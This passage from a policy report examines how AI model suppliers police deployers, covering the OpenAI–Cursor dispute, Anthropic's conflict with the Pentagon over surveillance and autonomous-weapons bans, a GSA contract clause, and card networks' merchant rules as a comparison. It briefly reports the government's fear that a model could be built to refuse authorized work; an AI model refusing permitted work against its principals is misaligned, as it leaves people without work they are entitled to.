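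On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline and left the models running. On December 2, the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would carry the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams had made it possible. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, adds that the agreement will make Astra available to more developers and businesses.

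### Safety or rivalry

There is a good case that OpenAI was acting mainly as a competitor. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive instrument that strengthened Codex. Musk had also spent much of the year fighting OpenAI in court. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a jury dismissed his lawsuit because he had filed it too late. OpenAI also gave the longest possible notice and then extended the deadline, which a supplier would be unlikely to do if it believed a customer was endangering people.

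Competition with Cursor cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as threats to Cursor's business in March, months before the sale closed, and both were still supplying it then. The change in August was Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. OpenAI had specific grounds for distrusting SpaceX, including an admission under oath, and its decision to withhold Astra but leave older models in place is consistent with concern about what SpaceX might do with the most capable model.

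OpenAI most likely wanted to stop a rival from training on its outputs. That is a legitimate reason to enforce a contract, and distillation can also weaken safety if the copied model lacks the original's safeguards. But enforcing the contract for this reason mainly protects OpenAI's commercial position. The notice mentioned safety "at scale" without identifying any danger to Cursor's users, and the protections announced in December concern how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the agreement, so it may contain other protections.

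Anthropic's conduct also suggests that commercial relationships shape these decisions. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's terms gave it broader grounds for dropping Cursor than OpenAI had, but that Anthropic was buying computing power from SpaceX, Cursor's parent company. The site is little known and cannot show what Anthropic's managers were thinking. Still, Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX gave it an obvious reason to be lenient with Cursor.

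A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had itself cut most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* reports that the episode alarmed Cursor's staff. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing power. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another start-up bought Windsurf in July, and Claude returned without anyone suggesting that Windsurf had become safer.

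### The four cases compared

| Deployer | Who discovered the breach | Time to action | Sanction | Effect on the deployer's practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, 2025 | A consumer group | Days after the report | Suspension, apparently lifted later that month | Paused sales and reviewed its safeguards; no published proof of the result |
| Delphi, 2024 | Press inquiries preceded the suspension | Days | Suspension | Took the bot down |
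| Cursor, 2026 | No breach by Cursor alleged | Notice 14 days after the sale closed | Planned termination and no new models, later reversed | New limits on the use of models and outputs; no known change in user safety |
| Windsurf, 2025 | No breach alleged | Before any sale; under five days' notice | Loss of most direct access, later restored | None known |

The two deployers that OpenAI accused of a breach both made changes quickly. In both cases an outsider had drawn attention to the problem, as The Guardian did with Microsoft and the Israeli military. This makes outside testers valuable to suppliers, who could do more to protect them. Klyman cites research finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy, so a researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers can lose the account needed for the work. More than 350 researchers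 and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

Cursor and Windsurf had at least as much reason to fear their suppliers as FoloToy and Delphi did, although nobody had accused them of unsafe conduct. If deployers think they can lose access to a model because of who owns them, they have less reason to spend money on safety to keep it. A supplier could reduce this problem by stating whether a suspension is due to a breach, a change of owner or a commercial decision, and what steps would end it.

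Four publicized cases are a poor sample of how suppliers respond to breaches. If a private warning led a start-up to replace its age check, the press would never report it, so suppliers may well handle most breaches with milder sanctions than the ones in these cases.

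## Customers that refuse the terms or go elsewhere

FoloToy stopped selling its toys soon after losing access to OpenAI's model. A more powerful customer can demand that the supplier drop the condition, and a customer of any size may find a similar model elsewhere. Either response can defeat even a condition that is clearly worded and easy to check. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded to Anthropic's conditions in both ways.

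### Two restrictions on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than other customers. For example, they could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

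*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these bans as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the bans through its software. A monitoring tool in the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The department did not treat the bans as a security problem while they were in force, and during that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

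In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The department was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

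Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. The same day, a senior defense official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

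### Who should decide on military uses

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint are accountable for how the country fights, while Anthropic's managers are not. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The department also had a practical objection to how exceptions would work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to a ban.

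Anthropic replied that it was judging its own product, not military operations. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to buy a different model, which everyone agreed it could do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a defense contractor from using Claude for its own payroll.

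The department also claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The government later emphasized a different risk, that Anthropic could secretly train its preferences into a model before delivery. Lack of access after delivery does not rule this out, though the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

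### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law behind the designation did not cover Anthropic's conduct. Under her ruling, the department could still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

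The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. In April, the court declined to suspend the department's decision while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want judges managing military purchases during a conflict.

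On September 25 the court upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work.

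On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

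If the September ruling stands, any supplier that insists on a restriction the department dislikes will have to consider the risk of exclusion. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency. Anthropic could survive such losses, but many smaller suppliers would have to give in.

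### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI said the agreement permitted all lawful purposes but set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, based largely on existing law and department policy. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier.

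In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, but limits tied to current law and policy do protect a supplier less than its own ban would, because the department can rewrite its policies. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but did not necessarily prevent them.

The government still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos. In April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on it with White House officials, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic had more leverage where no rival offered an equivalent model.

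### A purchasing rule for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed similar terms in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the supplier to retrain its model. It would also have overridden any conflicting terms in the supplier's commercial agreements.

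The draft also gave the government much stronger rights over suppliers than suppliers usually have over deployers. Agencies could test a system at any time with their own benchmarks, and suppliers had to report security incidents within 72 hours. A customer with enough buying power can evidently get inspection and reporting terms that model developers' standard contracts lack.

Baker Botts, a law firm, illustrates the draft's effect on deployers with the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its model supplier's compliance with the clause, while using the model under standard terms it could not negotiate. If those terms forbade something the agency wanted to do, the company would have had to break one contract or the other.

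After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version in June. This version dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and limited agencies to the work described in the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also required contractors to pass specific duties to the companies that develop, host, adapt or deliver the model. GSA incorporated some public comments and issued the clause on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Its effective date is October 19 (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

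### How much harm a refusal prevents

Most deployers cannot threaten a supplier as the Pentagon did, but many can switch to another. How much a refusal achieves then depends on four things.

- **The number of rivals.** More rivals make it likelier that one of them will accept the customer.
- **Their terms.** Ten rivals with the same age-check rule leave a refused chatbot company no better off than one would. A single capable rival without the rule is enough to let it continue.
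- **The cost of switching.** An app that already offers several models, as Cursor does, can drop one almost immediately. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.
- **The quality gap.** If the replacement is noticeably worse, the product may lose users or fail at the harmful task.

Suppose a developer refuses to supply 100 companion apps that don't check users' ages. All the figures are invented. Each app reaches 1,000 minors, so together they reach 100,000. Ten apps add an effective check and keep their access, ten close, and 80 move to a rival that doesn't require checks. The rival's model is less engaging, so a quarter of the minors on those 80 apps leave.

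minors still reached: 80 × 1,000 × 75% = 60,000

reduction: (100,000 − 60,000) ÷ 100,000 = 40%

The result changes a great deal with the market:

| Invented case | Apps that move | Minors who stay on them | Minors still reached | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally good rivals, none requiring checks | 95 | 100% | 95,000 | 5% |
| A rival with a weaker model and no required checks | 80 | 75% | 60,000 | 40% |
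| All major suppliers require checks; only an open-weight model remains | 40 | 70% | 28,000 | 72% |

These numbers are counts of minors and don't measure harm. If the replacement model has weaker safeguards, each minor who stays may be in more danger than before. In the middle case, the refusal would increase total harm if the risk to each remaining minor rose by more than two-thirds, because 60,000 × 1.67 is about 100,000. A developer that refuses a customer should consider where the customer is likely to go. A warning with a deadline might protect more children than an immediate cutoff.

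The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Some apps may install age checks because they have seen others lose access, so the supplier never has to refuse them. This effect is probably strongest when switching is expensive, whereas in the first case an app loses almost nothing by ignoring the rule until the supplier acts.

### After the weights are public

A customer that a supplier refuses to serve can switch to an open-weight model, which no supplier can take away once it is downloaded. A developer can attach conditions to the download, as Responsible AI Licenses do, but a start-up that broke them would still have the files, and its chatbot would keep running. A stricter license on the next version would not apply to copies people already had.

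Further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, but Ansari finds that controls on the platform that runs it can remain in place. A company that hosts open-weight models can therefore still verify customers, filter prompts and replies, limit usage, and close accounts. A website that distributes the model files can remove them, which stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

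These powers do not reach a company that runs the model on its own servers, and other customers can choose among many competing hosts. According to research Ansari cites, open-weight models make control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and restricting access to these models without also governing hardware merely moves the risk. Ansari rates none of the study's twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys AI. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

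In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap hardly matters for a companion chatbot, because a year-old model can hold a convincing conversation. It matters more for finding unknown flaws in software, where a few months may give defenders time to fix them. Refusing access to the most capable model can delay a dangerous customer, but probably not for much longer than it takes open-weight models to catch up. Vetting customers is therefore more worthwhile for new hacking and biology models than for general models that already have close substitutes.

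### Acting together

Suppliers could limit how many customers move to another supplier by telling one another whom they have banned, or by adopting the same minimum terms. The card industry keeps a shared list of merchants that banks have dropped. Model developers do not appear to have a public equivalent for business customers.

AI developers share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Distillation gives developers a strong common interest in sharing information. That interest is weaker for user safety, because a chatbot company dropped by one developer is a potential customer for another.

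The Tech Coalition's Lantern program, launched in 2023, may be a better model for sharing safety concerns. Technology companies use it to exchange signals about accounts that break their rules on child sexual exploitation. A signal, such as an email address, prompts another company to investigate under its own policies, so a single mistake does not automatically exclude someone everywhere.

Sharing bans among developers carries a serious risk of spreading mistakes. If other developers had automatically copied the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in the first half of 2026, the account holders might have lost access to several models at once. A shared list of banned deployers would need to give the rule each had broken, the evidence and an expiry date, and deployers would need a way to challenge their entries. The list should leave out decisions made without alleging a breach, such as OpenAI's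 notice to Cursor. The list would also depend on good identity checks.

Common minimum terms would address the problem more directly, since a customer turned away by one supplier would face the same terms at the next. Several large AI companies took a step in this direction in 2024 by adopting shared principles, drawn up by the child-safety group Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, for keeping their models from producing child sexual abuse material. Agreement was relatively easy because the material is illegal and no reputable company wants to sell it. Age checks would be harder to agree on, because they cost suppliers legitimate revenue and any company that didn't join could take the customers the others lost. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree to.

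Common terms might not have stopped the Pentagon either. If every American developer had kept Anthropic's two bans, the department would have had no willing American supplier of comparable models, but Hegseth had already raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. OpenAI had made a deal with the department, although employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Congress could write the two bans into law, which would bind the department and every supplier. That would also answer the government's objection to a private veto, because elected representatives would have set the limits.

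## How card networks make banks police merchants

Unlike model developers, card networks have minimum terms that cover nearly every merchant and a shared list of merchants that banks have dropped. Visa and Mastercard built this system by contract over several decades. They make banks responsible for merchants, fine the banks when merchants break the rules, and seldom deal with merchants themselves.

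### From network to merchant

Suppose a subscriber pays the companion chatbot start-up $15 by card. The subscriber's bank, called the issuer, approves the charge. The acquirer collects the money. It is the bank that connects a merchant to the card network and is accountable to the network for that merchant. The network carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules. A small start-up would probably deal with an acquirer only through a payment facilitator such as Stripe or Square, which brings many small merchants into the system under an acquirer's sponsorship.

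Mastercard's June rulebook (2026) requires acquirers to ensure that their merchants follow its rules, and makes acquirers answerable to Mastercard and to other banks if the merchants do not. This responsibility extends to merchants signed up by a facilitator and to outside companies that a merchant uses for its card business. The merchant's contract must contain the substance of the network's rules and may not limit the acquirer's responsibility. Visa (2024) also holds acquirers liable for their merchants and agents, and requires merchants to accept that Visa can limit or end their agreement with the acquirer.

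Mastercard requires an online marketplace to verify the identities of its sellers and their principal owners, sign a contract with each seller, and accept liability for what the sellers do. These rules work like a flow-down clause in a model developer's terms, except that a party that can pay is liable at each level.

Acquirers must also screen merchants before accepting them, in addition to doing the identity checks that money laundering law requires. They confirm that the business is genuine and legal, and look it up on the shared list. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), an acquirer that does not correct faults in its screening within 30 days can owe up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, with a limit of $500,000 in twelve months. Acquirers must screen a merchant again if its owner, country or line of business changes.

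### One breach from start to finish

Suppose the start-up adds a feature that sells generated pictures, and some users buy sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. Mastercard's rulebook (2025) banned the sale of images that are "patently offensive" and lack serious artistic value. The 2026 edition explicitly extends the ban to AI-generated images and adds unauthorized synthetic depictions of a real person's likeness as an example. The start-up is therefore breaking Mastercard's rules, even if its model developer's usage policy allows the pictures.

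1. **Detection.** A victims' group complains to Mastercard. Cases can also begin with the police, a copyright owner, a trade body or Mastercard's own staff.
2. **Notice.** Mastercard confirms that the site accepts its cards, opens a case and contacts the acquirer. The start-up hears about it from its payment facilitator.
3. **Investigation.** The acquirer has five business days to respond, or two if a government body started the case or Mastercard so decides. It must supply a plan for fixing the problem, the merchant's application and contract, monthly sales figures for up to a year, and any record of its search of the shared list.
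4. **Fine.** Mastercard decides whether a breach occurred and how much the acquirer owes.
5. **Review.** The acquirer has 30 days to ask a senior Mastercard officer to review the fine, for which Mastercard may charge $500. The officer may decline to act, and any decision is final. The rules give the start-up no right to ask for a review.
6. **Passing on the cost.** The acquirer recovers the fine from the facilitator, and the facilitator recovers it from the start-up, as far as their contracts allow.
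7. **Termination and listing.** If the acquirer drops the start-up for a listed reason, it must add the start-up to the shared list within five calendar days.

The standard fine is $200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer has clear and convincing evidence that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it can instead pay $2,500 a day from the first day of the breach. Eighty days at that rate comes to $200,000, so an acquirer that lacks the records to prove a shorter breach pays as if the breach had lasted 80 days.

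Mastercard may also reduce the fine, depending on who found the breach and how quickly it ended. A 30-day breach would cost the acquirer $75,000 before any reduction. The table shows what it would owe after the usual reductions, with and without an approved company monitoring its merchants' websites.

| What happened | With approved monitoring | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer found and stopped the breach before Mastercard did | $0 | $0 |
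| Mastercard found it, and it stopped within two business days | $18,750 | $56,250 |
| Mastercard found it, and it continued for longer | $75,000 | $75,000 |

These reductions give banks a good reason to look for breaches, since a bank that finds one first owes nothing. A bank that has hired a monitoring company but still missed a breach has a strong reason to act fast, because a delay of a few days would quadruple its fine.

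Acquirers and facilitators often hold back part of a merchant's sales as a reserve against losses. If the start-up were fined $75,000 and had $30,000 in reserve and no other assets, the facilitator or the bank would have to pay the remaining $45,000. So both risk their own money when they accept a merchant they know little about.

If a bank keeps ignoring notices, or receives several, Mastercard can order an outside audit of how the bank handles merchants. Mastercard chooses the auditor, and the bank pays for the audit.

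### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard calls its list MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants, and Visa has a similar screening service. A bank that drops a merchant may list it for any of eleven reasons, including illegal transactions, excessive chargebacks, identity theft and insolvency. The record stays on the list for five years.

An entry can name up to five owners. The search compares their names, addresses and phone numbers as well as the company's, and finds names that sound similar, such as "Easy" and "EZ". The next bank's search can therefore still find a founder who starts again under a new company name.

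A listed merchant can still accept cards if another acquirer takes it on, but many will not because they would be liable for its next breach. The merchant can ask the bank that listed it to remove the entry, and the bank must answer within 30 days. But Mastercard removes a listing only if the bank reports that it was a mistake or, where the reason was poor data security, if the merchant has since met the standard, so in most disputes the bank decides whether its own listing was wrong. Mastercard at least forbids banks to threaten merchants with a listing to collect minor debts.

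### Disputed charges as a warning

A chargeback happens when a cardholder disputes a payment and the issuer takes the money back through the acquirer. Chargebacks give the networks a standard customer complaint that they can count for every merchant, which AI suppliers do not have.

Mastercard calculates a merchant's chargeback rate by dividing its chargebacks in one month by its transactions in the month before. If the start-up took 10,000 payments in May and had 160 chargebacks in June, its rate would be 1.6%. A merchant that loses its acquirer can go on the shared list for excessive chargebacks if its rate is above 1.5% and the disputed payments come to at least $5,000.

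Visa counts disputes and fraud reports together and focuses on payments made without a physical card. From April 2026, in most regions, it labels a merchant "excessive" if these cases reach 1.5% of the merchant's transactions and number at least 1,500 in a month. Visa charges the acquirer $8 for each case. A merchant with 100,000 online payments and 1,600 cases would cost its acquirer $12,800 that month. Visa leaves proprietary information and some security details out of its public rulebook, so outsiders cannot fully check how its system works.

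On July 24, 2026, Mastercard added duties for merchants that may be running scams. Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* explains them from the point of view of a company that must carry them out. It has 72 hours to investigate a merchant when:

- the merchant's approval rate, the share of attempted payments that issuers accept, drops sharply or falls below 30% over 72 hours in which it handled more than 25 purchases;
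- Mastercard sends a letter linking the merchant to a suspected scam;
- a monitoring company flags the merchant for a possible scam or illegal activity.

Merchants with less than six months' history and more than 500 transactions a month face stricter triggers. One is a rate of refunds and chargebacks above 5% over 30 days. Mastercard counts refunds because a dishonest merchant can keep its chargebacks low by quickly refunding angry customers. Another is two issuers each reporting that a cardholder was tricked into paying.

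If the investigation confirms a scam, the acquirer must immediately stop the merchant's Mastercard and Maestro payments and put the merchant on the list. If not, the merchant stays under watch and the acquirer keeps a record of its reasons.

Payment companies describe the triggers differently. Checkout.com gives the sharp drop in approvals as 50%, while Solidgate's *Mastercard scam merchant monitoring* gives it as 50 percentage points, for example from 95% to 45%. A merchant whose approval rate fell from 90% to 44% could therefore face an investigation at Checkout.com but not at Solidgate.

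The Paypers' *Mastercard's new scam merchant initiative* presents the change as a move toward judging whether a merchant can be trusted before it does much harm. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* objects that refunds, chargebacks and issuers' complaints arrive only after customers have lost money. That is true of those triggers, but Mastercard also requires acquirers to scan a new merchant's website before the merchant can take its first payment, which can prevent harm.

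### The data security standard

The best-known practice that card networks require is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which they introduced in 2004 to protect card numbers from thieves. Its twelve main requirements include encryption, limits on who can see card data, and regular security tests. Every merchant that handles card data must comply, but Mastercard asks for proof only from the larger ones.

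| Level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | How the merchant checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | A yearly report by a qualified outside assessor or a certified internal one |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | A yearly self-assessment, which an assessor must support for some types of questionnaire |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million | A yearly self-assessment, which the acquirer reviews |
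| 4 | All other merchants | Must comply; a self-assessment is generally optional |

Mastercard can move a merchant to a higher level, and it also places any merchant that meets Visa's test for one of the first three levels at that same level. If the start-up had 20,000 subscribers paying monthly, it would take 240,000 card payments a year. If 40% of those were on Mastercard, the 96,000 Mastercard payments would put it in Level 3. It would fill in a questionnaire about its own security, and Mastercard would not normally ask to see the answers.

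Even at Level 1, the assessor can be one of the merchant's own employees, if that person has the right certificate. Merchants that use an outside firm normally choose and pay it themselves. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a reason for concern about both arrangements.

Fines for noncompliance rise with each violation in a calendar year. For Levels 1 and 2, the maximum rises from $25,000 for the first violation to $200,000 for the fourth. For Level 3, the range is $10,000 to $80,000. The acquirer owes the fine, but its contract usually lets it recover the money from the merchant.

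Merchants can skip the yearly proof if they meet several conditions, including using approved technology such as point-to-point encryption, or tokens for at least 75% of their transactions. A token is a number that stands in for the card number. If the facilitator's own form collects the card details and the start-up stores only a token, a thief who breaks into the start-up's database finds no card numbers. Because the supplier has built the safe practice into its service, the merchant's promises matter much less.

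### Who pays for a breach

When thieves steal card data from a merchant, the acquirer must arrange a forensic investigation. Mastercard can then charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each security requirement the merchant violated. If the theft affected at least 50,000 Mastercard accounts, Mastercard can also make the acquirer cover part of what issuers spent on replacing cards and watching accounts. The merchant has 180 days after the investigation to comply fully with the security standards, and Mastercard may move the merchant to Level 1.

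The acquirer may owe less, or nothing, if a qualified assessor confirms that the merchant was compliant when the theft happened and the acquirer meets several other conditions. This gives merchants and banks a reason to get the certificate, but they may argue for years about whether a certified merchant really was compliant.

These costs can be large. In 2010, thieves broke into the systems of Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer. Visa then took about $13.3 million from Genesco's two acquirers, which recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful, and they later settled. In 2015, Target agreed to pay Visa's card issuers up to $67 million after thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it.

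### Did the standard work?

The longest series on compliance comes from Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard and publishes the share that meet every requirement at an interim check. In the early 2010s, about one in nine did. The share reached 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 52.5% in 2017, 36.7% in 2018 and 27.9% in 2019, before rising to 43.4% in 2020. The companies assessed are mostly large organizations that had hired an assessor, so small merchants may well do worse. Verizon also counts a company that misses one requirement the same as one that misses fifty.

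Many companies meet the standard for their yearly assessment and then let their controls lapse. A contract that requires a yearly certificate does little to prevent that, and an AI supplier that asked deployers for a yearly safety report would probably have the same problem.

Verizon also reported that none of the victims in the nearly 300 payment card breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016 fully complied at the time. As evidence that compliance prevents breaches, this has two weaknesses. Most companies in those years failed some requirement, whether or not thieves attacked them. And an investigator who knows that thieves got in will look hard for the control that failed.

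Target had passed an assessment weeks before its 2013 breach. Heartland, a payment processor, had also been certified before its 2008 breach, which exposed about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies only after the breach became known. A certificate is weak evidence of security if a company can pass in September and be judged noncompliant in December. To measure the standard's effect, researchers would need to compare breach rates at similar companies that did and did not comply. No such comparison seems to have produced a clear answer.

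The evidence is better for a rule that only moved liability. From October 2015, American shops without chip readers generally had to pay for counterfeit fraud on chip cards, which issuers had usually paid for before. Visa reported that at shops with chip readers, counterfeit fraud was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. Visa was promoting chips, but the result is plausible because chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. Some of the fraud moved to remote payments, such as online purchases, where the Federal Reserve found that fraud rose from $3.4 billion in 2015 to $4.6 billion in 2016.

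### Pornhub, December 2020

On December 4, 2020, The New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, then one of the most visited websites in the world. Mastercard and Visa began to investigate. On December 8, Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users. Two days later, Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site, saying it had confirmed illegal content there, and Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate.

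On December 14, Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders, which cut the number of videos on the site from about 13.5 million to under 3 million.

Card networks have rarely had such a large effect so quickly, but they were not the only cause. The column and the threat of lawsuits also put pressure on Pornhub, which had changed its upload rule before the networks withdrew. Pornhub chose which videos to delete by uploader rather than by content, so it must have deleted lawful videos along with illegal ones. Nobody has published a reliable count of either. Performers whom Pornhub had already verified also lost card payments, while the site kept earning money from advertising.

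Mastercard then responded to the episode with a standing rule for all adult sites, which took effect in October 2021. A site that accepts uploads must verify each uploader's age and identity against a government ID and require uploaders to keep written consent from everyone shown. It must review content before publication, resolve complaints within seven business days, and send its acquirer a monthly report of flagged content and takedown requests. If Mastercard asks, the acquirer must give it a login to the site's members-only pages for up to seven days.

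The last two duties let Mastercard's staff check what is behind the site's paywall themselves, rather than rely on what the site tells them. Model developers still have to rely on what deployers tell them.

### Visa and the MindGeek lawsuit

In 2021, Serena Fleites and other plaintiffs sued Pornhub's owner, MindGeek (now Aylo). Fleites says that a sexually explicit video of her at age 13 appeared on Pornhub. The plaintiffs also sued Visa, alleging that it knowingly helped MindGeek make money from such videos.

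Visa argued that it was the wrong defendant because it had not made, uploaded or hosted any video, it did business with banks and not directly with the website, and its rules forbade illegal content. It also warned that holding a network responsible for what merchants sell could disrupt the whole payments industry.

In July 2022, Judge Cormac Carney refused to dismiss the claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to profit from child sexual abuse. He pointed to December 2020, when MindGeek removed some ten million videos after losing card payments, which suggested that Visa could have forced a change earlier. The ruling did not find Visa liable. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped letting people use their cards to buy advertising through MindGeek's ad business. Visa's chief executive, Al Kelly, disagreed with the ruling and said the company did not make moral judgments about lawful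 purchases.

The ruling is a problem for any supplier that polices its customers, because a supplier that shows it can stop a harm gives plaintiffs a reason to ask why it did not act sooner.

### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

In the summer of 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop processing sales of video games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for computer games, added a rule in mid-July against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It then removed adult games, many with incest themes. Press accounts put the total in the hundreds.

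The smaller store itch.io reacted more drastically. On July 24 it hid all the works it classed as adult, thousands in total, from its search and browsing pages. It said it had to act quickly to keep its payment services and would review the content afterward. About a week later it began listing free adult works again, but paid ones stayed hidden while it looked for a payment company that would accept them. Most of these works were presumably legal, and some creators lost their income because other people had made offensive games.

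The companies in the chain blamed one another. On August 1, Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead spoken to processors and their banks. Valve said the processors and banks then rejected its policy of selling games that are legal to sell, citing Mastercard's rule against illegal or brand-damaging transactions.

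Both accounts could be true. The Mastercard rulebook in force that July covered much more than illegal content. It banned transactions that "may damage the goodwill" of the company, as well as "any other material" it considered unacceptable to sell. An acquirer facing a $200,000 fine under such a vague rule has good reason to refuse anything doubtful, even if Mastercard has never reviewed a game or asked the acquirer to refuse one.

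This is a serious fault in the system. Liability makes banks overcautious as well as careful, and a merchant cannot appeal to the card network whose rule it allegedly broke. Such cases have strengthened calls for fair-access rules in banking.

### Civitai, 2025

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images, including small add-ons that make a model reproduce a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Most of the models were on Civitai, and 96% of them depicted women.

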